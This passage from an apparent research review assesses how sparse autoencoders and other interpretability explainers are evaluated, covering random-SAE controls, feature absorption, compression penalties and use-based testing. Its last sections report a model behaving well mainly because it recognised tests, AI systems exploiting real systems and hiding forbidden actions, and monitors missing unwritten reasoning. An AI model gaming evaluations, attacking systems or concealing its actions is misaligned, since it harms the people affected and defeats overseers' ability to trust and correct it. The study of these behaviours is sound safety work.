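Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call the limit informative if it is lower than the loss from giving every token equal probability. This standard is easy to meet. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so equal probabilities give a loss of log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits per token, while Braun and colleagues measured a loss of 3.139 nats, or about 4.5 bits, for GPT-2 small. An SAE can therefore meet the standard while losing much of the model's predictive ability. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also state that they are not testing whether people can understand the latents.

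### Labels that nearly random SAEs can earn

Legibility scores have their own problems. Korznikov and colleagues ran an automated labelling test like the one in *SAEBench* on 200 random latents from each SAE, where guessing would score 0.5. A fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90 on average, and one whose dictionary vectors were constrained to stay close to their random starting points scored 0.88. The constrained SAE's latents included abstract topics, such as future deadlines, as well as single words.

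Freezing the encoder at random values made more difference. In that SAE, training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder, so chance largely determined which texts activated each latent. Only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7, though even that is surprisingly many. This is probably because similar texts have similar activations, so the texts furthest along even a random direction tend to have something in common. The label may then describe a real pattern in the target's activations, but SAE training contributed little to finding it, and the target may never use that direction.

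Heap, Lawson and colleagues tried the opposite control in 2025, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained ordinary SAEs on networks with random weights, and the latents could still look interpretable. A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on its input words. An SAE might find a latent for the word "stop", and a judge could confirm the label on new text. The label would describe the input correctly but tell us nothing about what a trained network had learned to do with it.

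The two controls show that the test mainly checks whether a latent is associated with something a person can name, though neither shows that every label is an illusion. Šekrst and Geld add that a label may capture something merely correlated with what the latent does, and such a label can do well on one dataset and fail on another.

### Splitting and absorption

In a larger dictionary, a latent for punctuation may split into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. The new labels may be more precise, but the reader has more of them to read and no longer has one latent for punctuation in general.

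Absorption does more harm. Suppose the target adds a vector g to the activation of every word that starts with S, and another vector w for the word "short". A faithful SAE would use two latents on "short", one for g and one for w. But if its dictionary has room, it can store g + w as a single vector for "short" and leave the general S latent inactive. The reconstruction is just as good with one fewer active latent, so the sparsity limit favours the combined vector. A person would still label the general latent "starts with S", and a monitor that relied on that label would miss "short". Label tests will seldom catch the error, because few randomly chosen passages contain the exceptions.

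He and colleagues suspect that splitting and absorption affected their SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B. On the outputs of attention layers, dictionaries with about 65,000 latents recovered the model's performance less reliably than dictionaries with 16,000 and the same number of active latents. At one early layer, the larger dictionary also had an unusually low FVE. They didn't measure splitting or absorption, so this explanation is a guess. A larger dictionary could always match the smaller one by leaving its extra latents unused, so the loss of fidelity must come from how training uses those latents.

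### Charging for the length of an explanation

If larger dictionaries give people more to read, perhaps an explainer should be penalised for its size. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed this for SAEs in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024). In Deshpande's summary of their criterion, the best SAE at a given level of fidelity is the one whose latent values and decoder have the shortest combined description. The reasoning is that an explanation should be shorter than what it explains, so a better fit that takes much longer to state may be no improvement.

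Here is an example with activations of 768 numbers and 8 bits for every number. One SAE has 16,384 latents and another has 65,536. With 32 active latents each, the larger SAE fits better, and the smaller one needs 40 to catch up. For every token, we have to state which latents are active and what their values are, which takes

log₂ C(m, k) + 8k bits

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from m. The dictionary itself takes 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits per latent, but we only have to state it once.

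| | 16,384 latents, 40 active | 65,536 latents, 32 active |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 101 million bits | 403 million bits |
| Which latents are active, per token | 401 bits | 394 bits |
| Their values, per token | 320 bits | 256 bits |
| Total for 1 million tokens | 821 million bits | 1,053 million bits |
| Total for 10 million tokens | 7,308 million bits | 6,906 million bits |

The larger dictionary saves about 70 bits per token, but it takes about 4.3 million tokens to make up for its extra length. The same accounting rules out a lookup table with one dictionary vector per activation, because each vector would take 6,144 bits, as many as stating the activation itself.

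One objection is that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. If 4 bits are enough for each number in the dictionary, the larger SAE breaks even after about 2.1 million tokens instead of 4.3 million. A standard theorem puts a fixed limit on how much switching between general-purpose languages can change a description's length, but that limit can be bigger than the difference between two SAEs. Bits are also a poor measure of a reader's effort. A latent for legal language and a latent for some mixture that nobody can name both take 6,144 bits. An NLA that writes "cattle" for Texas is about as concise as one that writes "Texas".

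This way of counting also leaves out the encoder, as the comparisons between VPD and transcoders did, so it favours explainers that do most of their computation there.

Another reason to penalize complexity is that a flexible explainer has more chances to fit by luck. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal include an optional penalty for this, which grows with ln C(m, P), where P is the number of latents in the pool and m is the number available to choose from. There are 120 ways to choose a pool of three latents from ten and 1,140 ways to choose one from twenty, so the logarithm rises from 4.8 to 7.0 even though the pool stays the same size. But they point out that the penalty isn't needed when researchers fix the pool before drawing the test data. Since fresh data can deal with lucky fits, the main remaining reason to penalize complexity is the reader's effort, which bits measure badly.

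### Where fidelity and legibility compete

Rudin criticises a well-known diagram from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows more accurate kinds of model as steadily less interpretable. The diagram has no units and is not based on data. Someone could just as easily draw a smooth curve relating fidelity to legibility without measuring the relationship.

Leo Gao, whose team trained the large GPT-4 SAE, suggested in a reply to Bushnaq treating explainability as a second axis alongside fidelity. He used "explainability" to mean whether people can state conditions both necessary and sufficient for a latent to be active. Progress would mean moving the frontier, the set of explainers that can't improve on one axis without getting worse on the other.

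This fits most of the evidence. As cross-layer transcoders grew, both their reconstructions and their automated legibility scores improved. In Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs, everything improved at first, and some abilities later declined. Doubling the number of active latents per token helped the Qwen3 SAEs, but it also doubled the number people had to consider.

So fidelity and legibility seem to compete only once an explainer is reasonably well trained and further fidelity takes more of a limited supply of words, latents or reading time. These experiments don't show where that point is in general, and it probably differs between architectures. A legibility score that barely separates trained SAEs from nearly random ones is also too crude to find it.

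### Judging explainers by use

Explainers could instead be judged by what they help people do, without comparing explained variance and legibility scores. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved in this direction in 2025. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a progress update by the team, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, which Korznikov and colleagues cite as evidence that SAEs underperform in practical applications.

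In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly, and would measure progress by experimental feedback. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, recommends proxy tasks, which are problems on today's models that stand in for more important ones later.

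The reasoning is that people want explanations for a purpose, and FVE and label scores are only proxies for how well an explanation serves it. If nearly random SAEs can score well on these proxies, researchers should test directly whether the explanations serve their purpose, and compare SAEs with simpler methods.

Nanda and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but largely because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations associated with awareness of being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need a complete account of the activations to do this.

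A useful tool can still misdescribe its target. The rise to 8% doesn't by itself show that the direction represented only awareness of testing, since subtracting it might also have made the model less careful in general. In a plainer case, He et al. looked for latents that were active while a model refused a harmful request, then used selected latents to make Qwen3 models refuse. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so a latent for apologising could pass this test under the label "refusal".

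The experiments on editing facts about cities are further evidence that a dictionary can be useful without accurately describing the model. Nearly random dictionaries did about as well as fully trained ones, and even completely random ones scored 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 after full training. Someone who only wanted to edit the facts could reasonably choose a nearly random dictionary, but not someone who wanted to find out how the model stores them.

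Asking people to predict the target's behavior comes closer to testing the explanation. Researchers could give one group the explanation and the input, give another group only the input, and ask both what the target will do. L2X's readers did something similar with movie reviews, but SAE evaluations often use a language model in place of a person. The test would be most informative on inputs where a label and its likely alternatives lead to different predictions. For the S latent, researchers would ask about "short" as well as "stop".

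Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards practical uses. Lindsey (3 December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly tried to understand models fully by decomposing them into readable components. Over the previous year, it had shifted substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction.

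Lindsey gives two practical reasons. First, newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only their outputs and written reasoning may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Second, AI systems, including Claude, have used cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

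Monitoring and investigation need different things from an explainer. A monitor can rely on a direction that nobody understands if it catches new cases without too many false alarms. An investigator, however, has to explain why a particular model attacked a particular system. If that explanation is false, developers may fix the wrong cause, even if the explainer scored well on reconstruction or readability.
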